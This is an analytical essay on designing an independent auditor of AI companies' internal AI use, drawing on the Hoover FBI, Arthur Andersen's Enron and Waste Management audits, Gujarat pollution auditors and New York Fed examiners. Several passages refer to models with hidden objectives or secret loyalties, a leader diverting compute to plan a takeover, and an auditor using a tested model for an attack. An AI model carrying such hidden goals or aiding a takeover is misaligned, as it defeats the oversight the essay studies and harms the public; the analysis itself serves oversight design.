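An AI auditor would most resemble Hoover's FBI in its ability to search records it already held. It could run a name check on a chief executive without opening an investigation or asking anyone's permission, and people would have reason to fear the search whether or not it took place. Searching would also take much less labour than it did for Hoover's staff, who had to compile their memoranda by hand. An AI system could summarise the log entries of every employee at every company overnight.

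The FBI could gather new information through agents, informants and wiretaps, and its targets included the politicians who voted on its budget. By contrast, an auditor restricted to AI companies' internal use would hold little about a senator's private life unless the senator or their staff used a company's internal models. Its targets would mostly be executives of rich companies with good lawyers, who are better able than most of the people in the FBI's files to fight back, but also to capture the auditor.

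An auditor's founders could also guard against Hoover's methods by limiting the director's term, forbidding private files and having an outside body review every search. But that body could also leak what it saw. At its 1975 hearings on the FBI, the Church Committee had to ask its own members, staff and witnesses not to reveal the contents of raw FBI files, because an inquiry into abuses of privacy could repeat them.

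An AI auditor could be more dangerous than Hoover's FBI in one respect. Hoover could learn about an opponent's plans from his files, but an auditor that had received a powerful model for testing might also be able to use it to carry out an attack.

### Does an auditor relocate power or reduce it?

The case against a central auditor is that it moves power instead of reducing it. *The main impact from automated AI production concentration*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that even the wisest sole leader is a single point of failure, and that concentrated influence increases the incentive for corruption. The post is about control over AI, but its reasoning also applies to an auditor everyone relies on. Brundage and colleagues favour mostly private auditing partly because it prevents any one institution from holding too much power over AI oversight.

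Giving one auditor this knowledge would increase the total amount of power rather than move it from the companies to the auditor. Companies would still have their models, staff and logs, and an executive planning to misuse a model would lose only secrecy. The auditor could compare the companies with one another, which none of them could do before. The effect would depend on whether the auditor used its power to restrain the companies or to help one of them.

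Defenders of the auditor can reply that a body that only observes AI use, without controlling powerful models, money or armed force, cannot seize a state. It can only make it harder for others to do so. An executive with a secret project would also have to deceive or win over the auditor. Without an auditor, only the companies would know how they use AI internally, and sometimes even they may not. *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* advises readers to assume that a company cannot see all its own internal use unless the company says otherwise. The person running a secret project may then be the only one who knows about it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Davidson estimates that a leader who secretly diverted 1% of a future developer's computing power could have the equivalent of a million highly capable people planning a takeover.

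A captured auditor could make things worse by giving false reassurance, but a rough calculation with invented numbers suggests that it would have to fail very often. Suppose that without an auditor, staff and journalists would expose 30% of secret projects, leaving 70% hidden. With an auditor, they relax and catch only 10%. If the auditor misses or conceals half of all projects, and its failures are unrelated to theirs, 45% stay hidden (0.5 × 0.9). On this measure, the auditor does harm only if it fails more than about 78% of the time (0.7 ÷ 0.9). However, if the person running the project has also captured the auditor, the auditor fails every time and 90% of such projects stay hidden. The calculation also leaves out the harm an auditor could do through threats, leaks or misuse of models.

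The reply also holds only if an auditor can see how models are used without gaining control of them, which is difficult in practice. Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment in which a team with a model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only send it requests did not. An auditor looking for secret loyalties may therefore need access that would also let it copy or run the model. It would also need capable AI to read the logs, as the evaluators at OpenAI did.

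Forethought proposes sharing AI's strategic abilities with auditors, legislators and others, so that no small group has them to itself. That makes sense when many bodies receive them, but a sole auditor with these abilities could see every company's internal AI use and exploit what it saw.

The defenders are therefore right if the models stay on the companies' machines, someone independent of both the companies and the auditor records how the auditor uses the models, and employees or legislators know enough to contradict a false report. The critics are right if the auditor keeps its own copies of the models, works in secret so that nobody can check what it leaves out, or answers to somebody who already has money or force. For example, a president who controlled the auditor would already command an army, so the auditor's lack of one would not protect anyone.

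## What did Arthur Andersen's failure show?

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms when Enron, the Houston energy company whose books it audited, went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron's 25,000 employees lost their jobs and $2 billion in pension savings, according to the Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal*, and within nine months Andersen had stopped auditing public companies. Its staff had worked inside Enron for far longer than any evaluator has spent at an AI company, and still approved the accounts. Enron's fees, the usual explanation, played a part, but court records and regulators' findings also point to pressures that would remain if somebody else paid the auditor.

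### What a financial auditor does

Companies that sell shares to the public publish yearly accounts prepared by their own managers. Managers have reasons to make the figures look better than they are, so US law requires an outside accounting firm to check them. The auditor tests a sample of transactions, checks whether the company has followed a set of rules called generally accepted accounting principles, and publishes an opinion for investors. An "unqualified" opinion means the auditor considers the accounts fair in all important respects. If the auditor finds an error, it can propose a correction. If the company refuses, the auditor must decide whether to let the error stand, qualify its opinion or withhold it.

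An auditor owes its loyalty to shareholders and the investing public, but the company it audits pays its fees. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. The Justice Department's brief to the Supreme Court, *Arthur Anderson LLP v. United States*, gives a higher total of about $58 million. Enron was Andersen's largest client in the United States. The audit team had more than 100 accountants, many with desks in Enron's building.

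Andersen also did internal auditing for Enron, the checks a company runs on its own finances. Andersen's outside auditors were therefore partly checking their colleagues' work. A U.S. Senate (2002) investigation blamed Enron's board for allowing this.

### How Enron overruled its auditor

Enron moved at least $27 billion, almost half of its assets, into entities that did not appear on its balance sheet. Its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran partnerships that traded with Enron, and made $45 million from them in two years. Four entities called "Raptors" were supposed to protect Enron against losses on its investments, but they relied on Enron's own shares for their value, so the protection would fail if the share price fell. When some of the Raptors made heavy losses, Andersen's team let Enron combine the results of all four, which hid the losses. Andersen's own technical experts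 judged this a "black-and-white" breach of accounting rules.

Andersen's Professional Standards Group advised audit teams on difficult questions and might have acted as a check on them, but Enron overruled it. *Andersen's Fall from Grace* (Brickey, 2003) describes how one member of the group, Carl Bass, questioned Enron's aggressive accounting. Enron's chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, asked Andersen to remove Bass, whom Enron considered "too rule-oriented", and Andersen did. This was a form of auditor shopping, which means choosing or switching auditors to get a more favourable verdict. Enron kept the firm but changed who judged its accounts there, so investors saw the same name on the audit opinion.

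Causey had once worked for Andersen, as had many of his colleagues at Enron. More than 85 Andersen accountants left to join Enron between 1989 and 2000, and some members of the audit team dealt mainly with former colleagues. David Duncan, who led the team, went on holiday with Enron executives. Auditors this close to a client may give it the benefit of the doubt without being bribed, particularly if they hope to work there one day.

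Andersen's doubts also didn't reach people who could have acted on them. A committee of Enron's board investigated the partnerships and published the Powers report. According to CNNMoney's *Enron scathed in report* (2002), the committee concluded that Andersen had failed in its audits and in its duty to tell the board about weak controls over the partnership deals. Andersen had also earned $5.7 million for advice related to the partnerships. Directors told Senate investigators that they never heard about Andersen's repeated concerns over the Raptors, although the investigators thought the directors knew enough to have asked.

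Andersen (2002) replied that Enron had collapsed because its executives and board made poor decisions, and that they were trying to shift the blame. Enron's managers did design the partnerships, but that did not excuse Andersen, because investors rely on auditors to object when managers design something misleading.

An embedded evaluator in Bass's position at an AI company would also need a way to reach the board without going through the team leader, and protection from removal at the company's request. At Enron, the route to the board depended on Duncan, the team leader, who had little wish to use it.

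### Waste Management and the cost of giving way once

Andersen had already failed in a similar way at Waste Management, a rubbish-collection company that it regarded as a "crown jewel" client. Until 1997, every chief financial officer and chief accounting officer in the company's history as a public company had come from Andersen. *Arthur Andersen LLP* (2001), an order by the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened year by year.

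In its 1993 audit of Waste Management, Andersen's team found errors of $128 million, enough to cut net income before special items by 12%. The company refused to correct them, but senior Andersen partners approved an unqualified opinion. Waste Management signed a plan to change its methods and write off the old errors, typically over five to seven years, which extended Andersen's concession beyond that one audit.

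Waste Management largely ignored the plan. In 1995 it made a $160 million gain on an unrelated deal and used it to cancel out old errors and current expenses without telling investors. Andersen's partners knew this broke the rules but approved the accounts. By 1996 the audit team had stopped tracking the plan. Andersen's manual required the team to consult senior partners if proposed corrections exceeded 8% of income, but that year's corrections came to 7.2%, partly because the company had again used gains to hide errors. The team did not consult the senior partners. New managers corrected the accounts in 1998 and found that Waste Management had overstated its pre-tax earnings by $1.43 billion.

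The SEC explained why an auditor that approves false accounts once finds it hard to stop. False accounts raise investors' expectations, which puts managers under more pressure to falsify the next year's accounts. The auditor must then either approve those too or expose its own earlier approval. An auditor on a public salary would face the same choice. Suppose an evaluator at an AI company accepts an executive's use of an unmonitored model in March as a temporary exception and leaves it out of that month's report. If the exception is still in place in September, the evaluator cannot report it without explaining the omission.

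Fees added to the pressure at Waste Management. The company capped the corporate audit fee but let Andersen earn more from "special work". Between 1991 and 1997 Andersen billed the company's headquarters $7.5 million for auditing and $11.8 million for other services, and a related consulting firm billed another $6 million. Robert Allgyer, the partner in charge, was also marketing director of Andersen's Chicago office, and Andersen based his pay partly on its billings to Waste Management.

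In June 2001 Andersen settled the case without admitting or denying wrongdoing. The SEC fined it $7 million, censured it and obtained a permanent injunction against further violations. The fine was a record, but Andersen had billed Enron that much about every six weeks in 2000. Andersen's North American managing partner played down the allegations, saying that they involved only one client and that some were more than seven years old (CNNMoney, *Andersen wrong on audits*, 2001).

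Andersen had meanwhile promoted Robert Kutsenda, one of the partners whom the SEC suspended, to manage risk for the whole firm. In that post he devised its policy on keeping and destroying client records. Andersen had also destroyed documents early in a previous scandal, at the property company Colonial Realty. In 1996 it settled federal fraud charges in that case for $10.3 million and avoided prosecution, partly because the prosecutor did not want to harm innocent employees.

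### Shredding, conviction and collapse

By 9 October 2001 Nancy Temple, an Andersen lawyer, had noted that an SEC investigation of Enron was "highly probable". On 12 October she suggested reminding the audit team of Andersen's document policy, which told staff to keep papers that supported the final opinion and destroy the rest, but to destroy nothing if litigation was threatened. The team had mostly ignored the policy until then. On 19 October Andersen learned that the SEC had opened an inquiry, and on 23 October Duncan told the whole team to comply with the policy. Staff shredded papers and deleted tens of thousands of emails and other files. They stopped on 9 November, the day after Andersen received the SEC's subpoena.

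The lost papers included drafts, notes and emails that might have shown what the auditors knew and who had disagreed. Accountants in Bass's group alone deleted hundreds of emails about Enron. A central auditor would hold similar evidence about its own conduct, so someone else would need to keep a copy that the auditor's staff could not delete.

Prosecutors charged Andersen with obstruction of justice in March 2002. The jury deadlocked after seven days and convicted the firm after three more. Andersen received a $500,000 fine and five years' probation. According to *Document Destruction After Arthur Andersen*, the jurors said they had relied mainly on a memo that Temple had altered, and less on the shredding.

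The Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005). The trial judge had told jurors that they could convict even if Andersen honestly believed it was acting lawfully. The Court held that the law required proof that the firm knew it was doing wrong, and a link to a particular official proceeding that the firm had in mind. The Court did not find Andersen innocent, but the firm was never retried. In December 2005, in *United States v. Andersen, LLP*, the Fifth Circuit sent the case back so that the government could move to dismiss it.

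SEC rules would have barred Arthur Andersen from auditing public companies after a felony conviction unless it received a waiver, and the SEC did not promise one. Many clients left, and by the end of August 2002 Andersen's US workforce had shrunk from 28,000 to fewer than 3,000.

Andersen had argued that an indictment would destroy the firm and punish thousands of people who had nothing to do with Enron. Brickey thinks prosecutors were right to go ahead, because earlier sanctions had changed little. A penalty between a small fine and destruction was briefly possible. Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, proposed splitting Andersen's auditing from its consulting and replacing its top managers, but only if prosecutors dropped their plan to charge the firm. Talks failed largely because Andersen would not admit guilt as a firm.

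### Did the fees corrupt Andersen?

If Andersen was unusually willing to please clients, its clients should have had to correct their accounts more often than the clients of other large audit firms. *Was Arthur Andersen Different?* (Eisenberg and Macey, 2004) compared how often about 1,000 large public companies restated their accounts between 1997 and 2001. After adjusting for the clients' size, region and industry, and for the year, it found no evidence that Andersen differed significantly from its rivals.

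Andersen may have been typical, in which case Enron could have happened to any of the large firms, but restatements are a rough measure. They cover only errors that somebody later found and corrected, and a count gives Waste Management's $1.43 billion restatement the same weight as a minor correction. A firm could look average on this measure and still be much worse in a few disastrous cases.

Knowledge at Wharton's *Do Accountants Who Act as Consultants Take Greater Care or Cut Corners* describes a study by David Larcker and a colleague, which found that auditors were more careful with the clients they depended on most for revenue, perhaps because a scandal at a large client would do them more harm. The study used more than 5,000 company-years of data from 2000 and 2001. It compared each client's share of its auditor's revenue with the client's accruals, the gap between reported earnings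 and cash flow. Large accruals can be a sign that managers have manipulated earnings.

Studies of non-audit fees disagree. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found more signs of manipulated earnings at companies that bought relatively more non-audit work from their auditors. *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) compared companies that restated their accounts with similar companies that did not, and found no consistent link between restatements and fees for internal auditing or for designing financial software.

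These averages may miss the pressure on individual partners. The Enron team made up less than half a percent of Andersen's US staff, so the firm had more to lose from a scandal than from an angry client, but Duncan's career depended on Enron. Andersen's treatment of Allgyer shows how a firm can pass this pressure on to one partner through pay. Fees are therefore a risk, but a poor guide to which audits will fail. Changing who pays the auditor would weaken one pressure but leave friendships, job offers and the need to defend past approvals.

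The later careers of Andersen's staff also count against the idea that it simply employed bad auditors. Researchers at Brigham Young University compared 199 former Andersen employees who had become partners at the four remaining large firms with 1,446 of their peers. The former Andersen staff appeared to do better audits, and only 0.8% of their clients later restated their accounts to correct mistakes. Watching their firm collapse may have made them more careful, or the other firms may have kept and promoted only the best of them.

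### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the PCAOB

Before Enron collapsed, auditors answered to both government agencies and professional bodies, and the Congressional Research Service (2002) noted that the bankruptcy had raised doubts about this oversight. Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Act bars auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. The company still pays its auditor, but a committee of its independent directors must choose the auditor and set the fee. The lead partner must step aside after five years, and the Act restricts moves from the audit team to top finance jobs at the client. It also created a new crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, of destroying documents to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that has not yet begun.

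The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation under the SEC's supervision. The PCAOB sets auditing standards, inspects audits and can fine or bar auditors. Compulsory fees from listed companies and brokers fund it, so an audit firm cannot threaten to take its business elsewhere. A firm can still try to cheat, as KPMG did by using stolen PCAOB inspection plans.

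In 2023 PCAOB inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinions in 46% of the audits inspected. The figure fell to 39% in 2024, and from 26% to 20% at the four largest firms. These rates do not mean that the companies' accounts were wrong, and they probably overstate the problem across all audits, because inspectors tend to choose riskier ones. But they show that more than twenty years after Enron, experienced auditors still often gather too little evidence, even when they know that an inspector may check their work.

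In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC. The plan failed in June, when the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that it did not belong in a budget bill. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, left in July at the request of the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins. In January 2026 the SEC appointed a new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, and three other new members. Congress had made the PCAOB financially independent of the firms it inspects, but its leaders still depended on the SEC for their jobs.

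### Too few to fail

Andersen's collapse left four large firms: Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Public Accounting Firms* (2003) found that the four audited over 78% of US public companies, and that those companies made 99% of all public companies' sales. Treasury & Risk's *GAO Says Four Accounting Firms Is Enough* (2008) describes a 2008 survey in which 82% of large public companies thought they had three or fewer possible auditors. Auditors may not sell certain consulting services to the companies they audit. A company that already buys those services from one of the four normally cannot hire that firm as its auditor, so it may have fewer than four firms to choose from.

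By 2008, GAO had not found that concentration had raised prices much, but its report that year warned that losing another large firm would further reduce choice and might make fees less competitive. GAO had also seen a danger that firms would believe they were "too few to fail", a phrase that Accounting Today's *Problems from Mergers?* quotes. A firm that expects prosecutors to spare it has less reason to behave well. GAO therefore wanted the government to hold individual partners and employees accountable where appropriate. It also saw a need for contingency plans in case one of the four firms left the market, according to Accounting Today's *An Uncertain, and Scary Future*.

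Prosecutors soon faced this problem with KPMG, which admitted in August 2005 that it had helped wealthy clients evade tax through fraudulent shelters. KPMG agreed to pay $456 million, and the Justice Department agreed to drop the charge against the firm if it kept to the terms. The department still prosecuted several former partners. It probably made the deal partly because it feared reducing four firms to three. That cannot have been the only reason, since KPMG admitted wrongdoing as a firm, which Andersen had refused to do.

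A central auditor of AI companies would be even harder to punish. When Andersen failed, its clients could hire one of the other large firms, which bought many of its offices and took on many of its staff. If a single body did all the inspection of internal AI use, closing it would leave every company without an inspector, possibly during the months when a new model was most dangerous. Its director could therefore expect to survive a scandal that would have ruined a replaceable auditor. A company with something to hide would benefit if a captured auditor stayed open, and also if it closed, because no one would inspect the company until the government built a new one.

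The government could still dismiss or prosecute individuals, as GAO suggested for accounting firms. That might be enough if a few people were at fault, but it would not fix an auditor whose whole staff was used to letting problems pass, as Andersen's partners did at Waste Management. In that case, another body would have to be ready to take over, with its own trained staff, a legal right to enter the companies, and copies of the old auditor's records.

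## Do public pay and random assignment prevent capture?

Enron chose and paid its auditor, and could have a troublesome accountant moved off the job. An obvious remedy is to have somebody else choose and pay the auditor. Researchers tried this with pollution auditors in India, in a package of reforms that also included checks on the auditors' findings, and false reports fell by about 80%. But examiners at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York have still deferred to the banks they supervise, even though those banks neither choose nor pay them. Taking selection and payment away from the company probably helps, but the checks in India may have mattered just as much.

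### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required factories likely to pollute heavily to submit an annual environmental audit. The factory hires and pays a private audit firm, whose staff visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the state regulator. The system has safeguards on paper. The regulator recertifies auditors every two years and can strike off those who file false reports, and no firm may audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

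Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) write in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that hardly anyone trusted the audit reports in practice. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping measurements and making up some of the figures.

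The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, kept the ordinary system. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the others, and the factory had to accept the choice. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool of money that the researchers had raised for the study. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

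The repeat visits also let the researchers measure false reporting. Emissions vary from day to day, so a single mismatch proves little, but honest errors should fall on both sides of the legal limit. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also visited a sample of factories under the ordinary system, without warning their auditors. The auditors had reported 7% of these factories as over the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, while the colleges found 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where a factory looks legal without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit.

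The new arrangement cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. But the new system did not eliminate false reports. Its auditors still put 39% of particulate readings just under the limit, while the colleges found only 14% there.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories with reformed audits than at the others. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so those slightly above it had little reason to clean up. These penalties included cutting off utilities such as electricity, which the regulator had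 done to about a tenth of the factories in the year before the study. Honest reports about AI companies might do much less to change the companies' behavior if nobody who received them could impose a penalty.

The experiment tested all the reforms together, so it cannot show how much random assignment or central pay achieved alone. Duflo and colleagues expected the reforms to depend on one another. An auditor who received a higher fee but faced no repeat checks could keep the fee and still take a bribe. Repeat checks would be less effective if factories could still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in work.

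The experiment provides weaker evidence on the separate parts of the reform. Reported pollution had been falling at the factories with reformed audits, but it jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when pay for accuracy began. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, provided nothing else changed at the same time. Under the ordinary system, auditors also became more accurate after a college unexpectedly checked one of their factories. Both findings concern checking the auditor's work, and the experiment provides no comparable evidence for central pay or random assignment on their own.

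### Random auditors and random targets

Choosing auditors at random is different from choosing at random what they inspect. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of random selection in the regulator's own inspections, run alongside the audit experiment. The regulator doubled the inspection rate at some factories and assigned the extra inspections randomly. Compliance rose only slightly.

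The probable reason is that inspectors already knew roughly which factories polluted most. When the regulator chose where to inspect, it visited half the factories less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. They also found that the regulator's information about pollution was poor, so better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

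An AI auditor could follow both lessons by assigning its staff to companies at random and letting them decide what to examine. An evaluator who noticed a powerful model with only three users would need to be free to spend the next month on it. But that freedom would also let an evaluator who favored the company ignore the model. A few random checks would make this riskier for the evaluator, even if they rarely found anything.

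### Examiners inside Goldman Sachs

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the US central bank, places examiners inside the largest Wall Street banks, much as an AI auditor would place evaluators inside companies. The banks must by law give the examiners the information they request. In 2009, after the New York Fed had failed to foresee the financial crisis, its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor and former banker, to find out why. Beim worked with eight senior officials and promised to keep the results secret, which encouraged candour.

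Beim found that examiners feared contradicting their bosses and that managers softened findings until everyone could agree on them. The investigative newsroom ProPublica reports that one supervisor told the review, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Beim refused senior officials' request to delete the remark. A commission investigating the crisis released the report in 2011, along with hundreds of other documents.

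Beim had recommended hiring examiners who would speak up. Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience helping banks follow the rules, joined the New York Fed's team at Goldman Sachs in October 2011. The New York Fed fired her seven months later. By then she had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations.

Some of the recordings concern a deal from January 2012. The Spanish bank Santander needed to show that it had enough capital to absorb losses. It paid Goldman a fee to hold some of its shares in a Brazilian subsidiary for a few years, which reduced the capital it needed. Michael Silva, who led the Fed team, called the deal "legal but shady". Segarra found a clause that seemed to require the New York Fed's approval, and Silva told the team he had never given it. When the team raised the clause with Goldman, an executive said it was there for Goldman's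 benefit, and the examiners moved on. Afterwards one examiner worried that pushing too hard might discourage Goldman from disclosing such deals in future.

Deference does not explain all of this. The New York Fed's top lawyer had warned Silva against claiming powers the Fed lacked, and Silva did not admire Goldman. He told the team how disappointed he had been when Goldman's executives initially refused to help rescue the bank Lehman Brothers in 2008. Examiners can dislike a company and still give way to it, especially if their legal powers are unclear.

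Segarra's main dispute was about conflicts of interest. She concluded that Goldman lacked the bank-wide policy on them that Fed guidance required. According to Segarra and another examiner, compliance specialists from the other bank teams agreed that Goldman's policies fell short. Silva then found a section on conflicts in Goldman's code of conduct and spent 40 minutes urging her to change her conclusion. She offered to submit her original conclusion and let her superiors overrule her, which would have left a record of the disagreement. Silva fired her a week later.

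The New York Fed (2014) said it had dismissed Segarra purely for her performance. It pointed out that she had never worked as an examiner before, that senior staff had taken her concerns seriously, and that she had asked for $7 million to settle her complaint. A court dismissed her lawsuit without ruling on whether her account was true. Some colleagues had complained that she was abrasive, and in the recordings she sometimes interrupts people. The recordings therefore don't establish why she lost her job, but they do show a manager pressing her to drop a finding before she had submitted it. That pressure came from her own employer, whereas Enron had to ask Andersen to remove Carl Bass.

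### Capture without bribes

Beim (2014) later told the Senate, in *Testimony of David O. Beim*, that he had found timidity at the New York Fed but no sign that it put the banks' interests ahead of the public's. He called this timidity a weak form of capture, in which the regulator does not strictly enforce rules meant to restrain companies. He traced part of it to the examiners' need for help in understanding what they saw.

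Beim had experienced this relationship as a banker. In 1979 he began building a business in swaps, then a new kind of financial contract. About a year later the New York Fed asked for an explanation, and Beim spent several hours teaching its officials. They still left with only an elementary understanding, while the bankers worked with swaps every day. A regulator can demand data, but bankers are more likely to explain the purpose of a deal to someone they get on with. In *Former Fed Bank Examiner Says Secret Tapes Show Fed Leniency*, an interview published by WILL, the reporter Jake Bernstein describes how the friendliness that helps examiners get information can turn into deference.

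An AI evaluator would often need the same kind of help. A log might show hundreds of copies of a model running an unusual training experiment, and the researcher who designed it may be the only person who can explain its purpose. If the evaluator reports that researcher to the board, it may later get a full log with no explanation. The evaluator can therefore lose help it needs by being strict, even if the company has no control over its pay.

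Examiners also want their colleagues' approval. In one recording from ProPublica's *The Carmen Segarra Tapes*, a manager tells Segarra that the word "definitely" should reflect a consensus, not only her own view. Such advice can prevent mistakes, and the New York Fed says its several layers of review are there to check facts. But if each layer can only soften a finding, the final report will be milder than what the examiner saw. An AI auditor could keep the evaluator's original finding beside the final version, so that a later reviewer could see who had changed it.

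*Improving Financial Institution Supervision*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, criticises Beim's 2009 report for treating capture as a management problem. Heritage expects capture to get worse if regulators are given more power. If Heritage is right, better managers would not be enough. But a regulator without power can be timid too, as Silva's difficulties with the Santander deal suggest.

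### Jobs with the banks

Examiners may also go easy on a bank because they hope to work there. Beim thinks every bright mid-career regulator has a hope like this, and noted that Silva left in 2013 for GE Capital, a finance company. PBS quotes Sheila Bair, a former head of the agency that insures US bank deposits, calling for a lifetime ban on regulators working for institutions they have regulated.

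The largest study of such moves gives this explanation little support. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected the careers of about 34,000 current and former US bank regulators from a professional networking site. If regulators were trading leniency for jobs, fewer should have moved to the private sector when their agencies were strict. Lucca and colleagues measured strictness by counting severe public enforcement orders, such as orders to stop a dangerous practice, for each agency, state and year. When enforcement was stricter, departures to the private sector were slightly higher, and many more people joined the agencies.

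Lucca and colleagues suggest that experience enforcing rules strictly makes regulators more valuable to banks, which need people who understand the rules. If so, the hope of a bank job could make regulators too strict, or lead them to favour complicated rules that only they can explain.

However, the study can't show how an individual examiner treated a future employer. An agency might issue many orders in a state while one examiner there ignored problems at a single bank, and those problems would not appear in the enforcement figures. Lucca and colleagues call the evidence "admittedly naïve". It counts against the idea that regulators as a group go easy on banks in return for jobs, but it is little help in judging the executive's friend on the inspection team, who would matter more in a coup.

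The same data show that skilled regulators are hard to keep. About 88% of those who started in 1988 stayed for at least three years, but only 64% of those who started two decades later did. The typical stay was six years, and people with advanced degrees stayed about two years less than others. Lucca and colleagues therefore warn that restricting moves to industry could make it harder to attract and keep the best people, according to Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight*.

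### Rotation and cooling-off periods

Regulators try to limit these attachments by moving examiners between companies and by making them wait before taking industry jobs. Dudley (2014) said in *Testimony on Improving Financial Institution Supervision* that the New York Fed moved examiners to another bank after three to five years. It had also begun to make them spend more time at headquarters, where they could compare banks and talk to senior managers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also limits how long a resident inspector may stay at one nuclear power plant.

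Dudley gave no evidence that rotation had reduced capture, and the cases above suggest that it is too slow to do so alone. The supervisor in Beim's report saw capture within three weeks, and Segarra worked at the New York Fed for only seven months. Rotated examiners also keep the same managers and habits. Gujarat barred auditors from auditing the same factory for more than three years, but false reporting was still widespread. An auditor who had to leave one factory could use a reputation for leniency to win work at another.

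Rotation also has a drawback, because each new evaluator would have to learn the AI company's systems and would depend most on its staff's explanations in the first few months. Overlapping terms would help, since an evaluator who knew the company well would still be there when a new one arrived.

A cooling-off period bars officials from certain jobs for some time after they leave. Under US law, some senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work at a bank they have examined. Beim thinks such rules have too many loopholes to have much effect, and wants Congress to bar all regulators from working for three years in the industry they regulated. A ban limited to banks an examiner had supervised would probably not have stopped Silva, who supervised Goldman and left for a different company. A three-year ban on the whole industry would have stopped him, but might also have deterred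 him from becoming an examiner. It is unclear whether the gain in independence would be worth the loss of staff.

### A small pool of AI evaluators

Random assignment worked in Gujarat, where there were many auditors. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms worked at factories in the study. Few organisations can inspect a frontier AI company, and METR has already worked with several of the leading companies. A central auditor would at least prevent companies from shopping among rival auditors, and it could still assign its own staff at random. But if only two of its staff could examine training data for a secret loyalty, the company would have a good idea of who would be sent.

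Many of the people with these skills learned them at the companies or still work with them. They may have friends there, own shares or hope to return. An auditor that refused to hire them might end up like the officials whom Beim taught about swaps. If it did hire them, it could make them sell their shares and keep them away from their former employers. That would deal with the most obvious conflicts, but they might still share the industry's view of what is normal, for example that senior researchers can use models without monitoring.

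A long cooling-off period would probably also have greater drawbacks in AI than in banking. Models change within months, so an evaluator barred from the industry for three years could return with outdated skills. The auditor could pay people during the ban or offer them research posts outside the companies, but both would be expensive.

Repeat checks would be easier to adopt, because they don't require evaluators without any ties to the industry. A second team could examine a random sample of the same logs without knowing the first team's conclusions, and the auditor could base part of its staff's pay on how the two sets of findings compare. Checking was simpler for the colleges in Gujarat, which could measure the same chimney again. Two competent evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a research project is suspicious, and if both once worked at the same company, they may overlook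 the same thing.

Planted test cases would avoid some of this difficulty. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which an inspector's employer secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. At an AI company, an outside body could add a fictitious project to the log, such as an unreleased model with three users and no stated purpose. The outside body would know the right answer in advance, and the test would catch evaluators who had stopped looking, as long as nobody at the company warned them. Evaluators who passed might still keep quiet about a friend's real project.

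## How much control do AI companies have over their evaluators?

AI companies still control most of what outside evaluators can do. They choose the evaluators, decide what those evaluators may see, remove confidential material from their reports and can decline to invite them back. But evaluators have published findings that the companies probably did not welcome, and the newest agreements let evaluators say publicly when a restriction affected their conclusions. This arrangement leaves a lot of room for capture, but it doesn't prove that capture has happened.

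### The dispute over publication

In September 2026 Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings without Anthropic editing them, and OpenAI promised editorial independence a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish and feared that embedded staff might take trade secrets to rivals.

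Stan (2026) reports the companies' replies in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve new firms' reports while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could say when the cuts were large.

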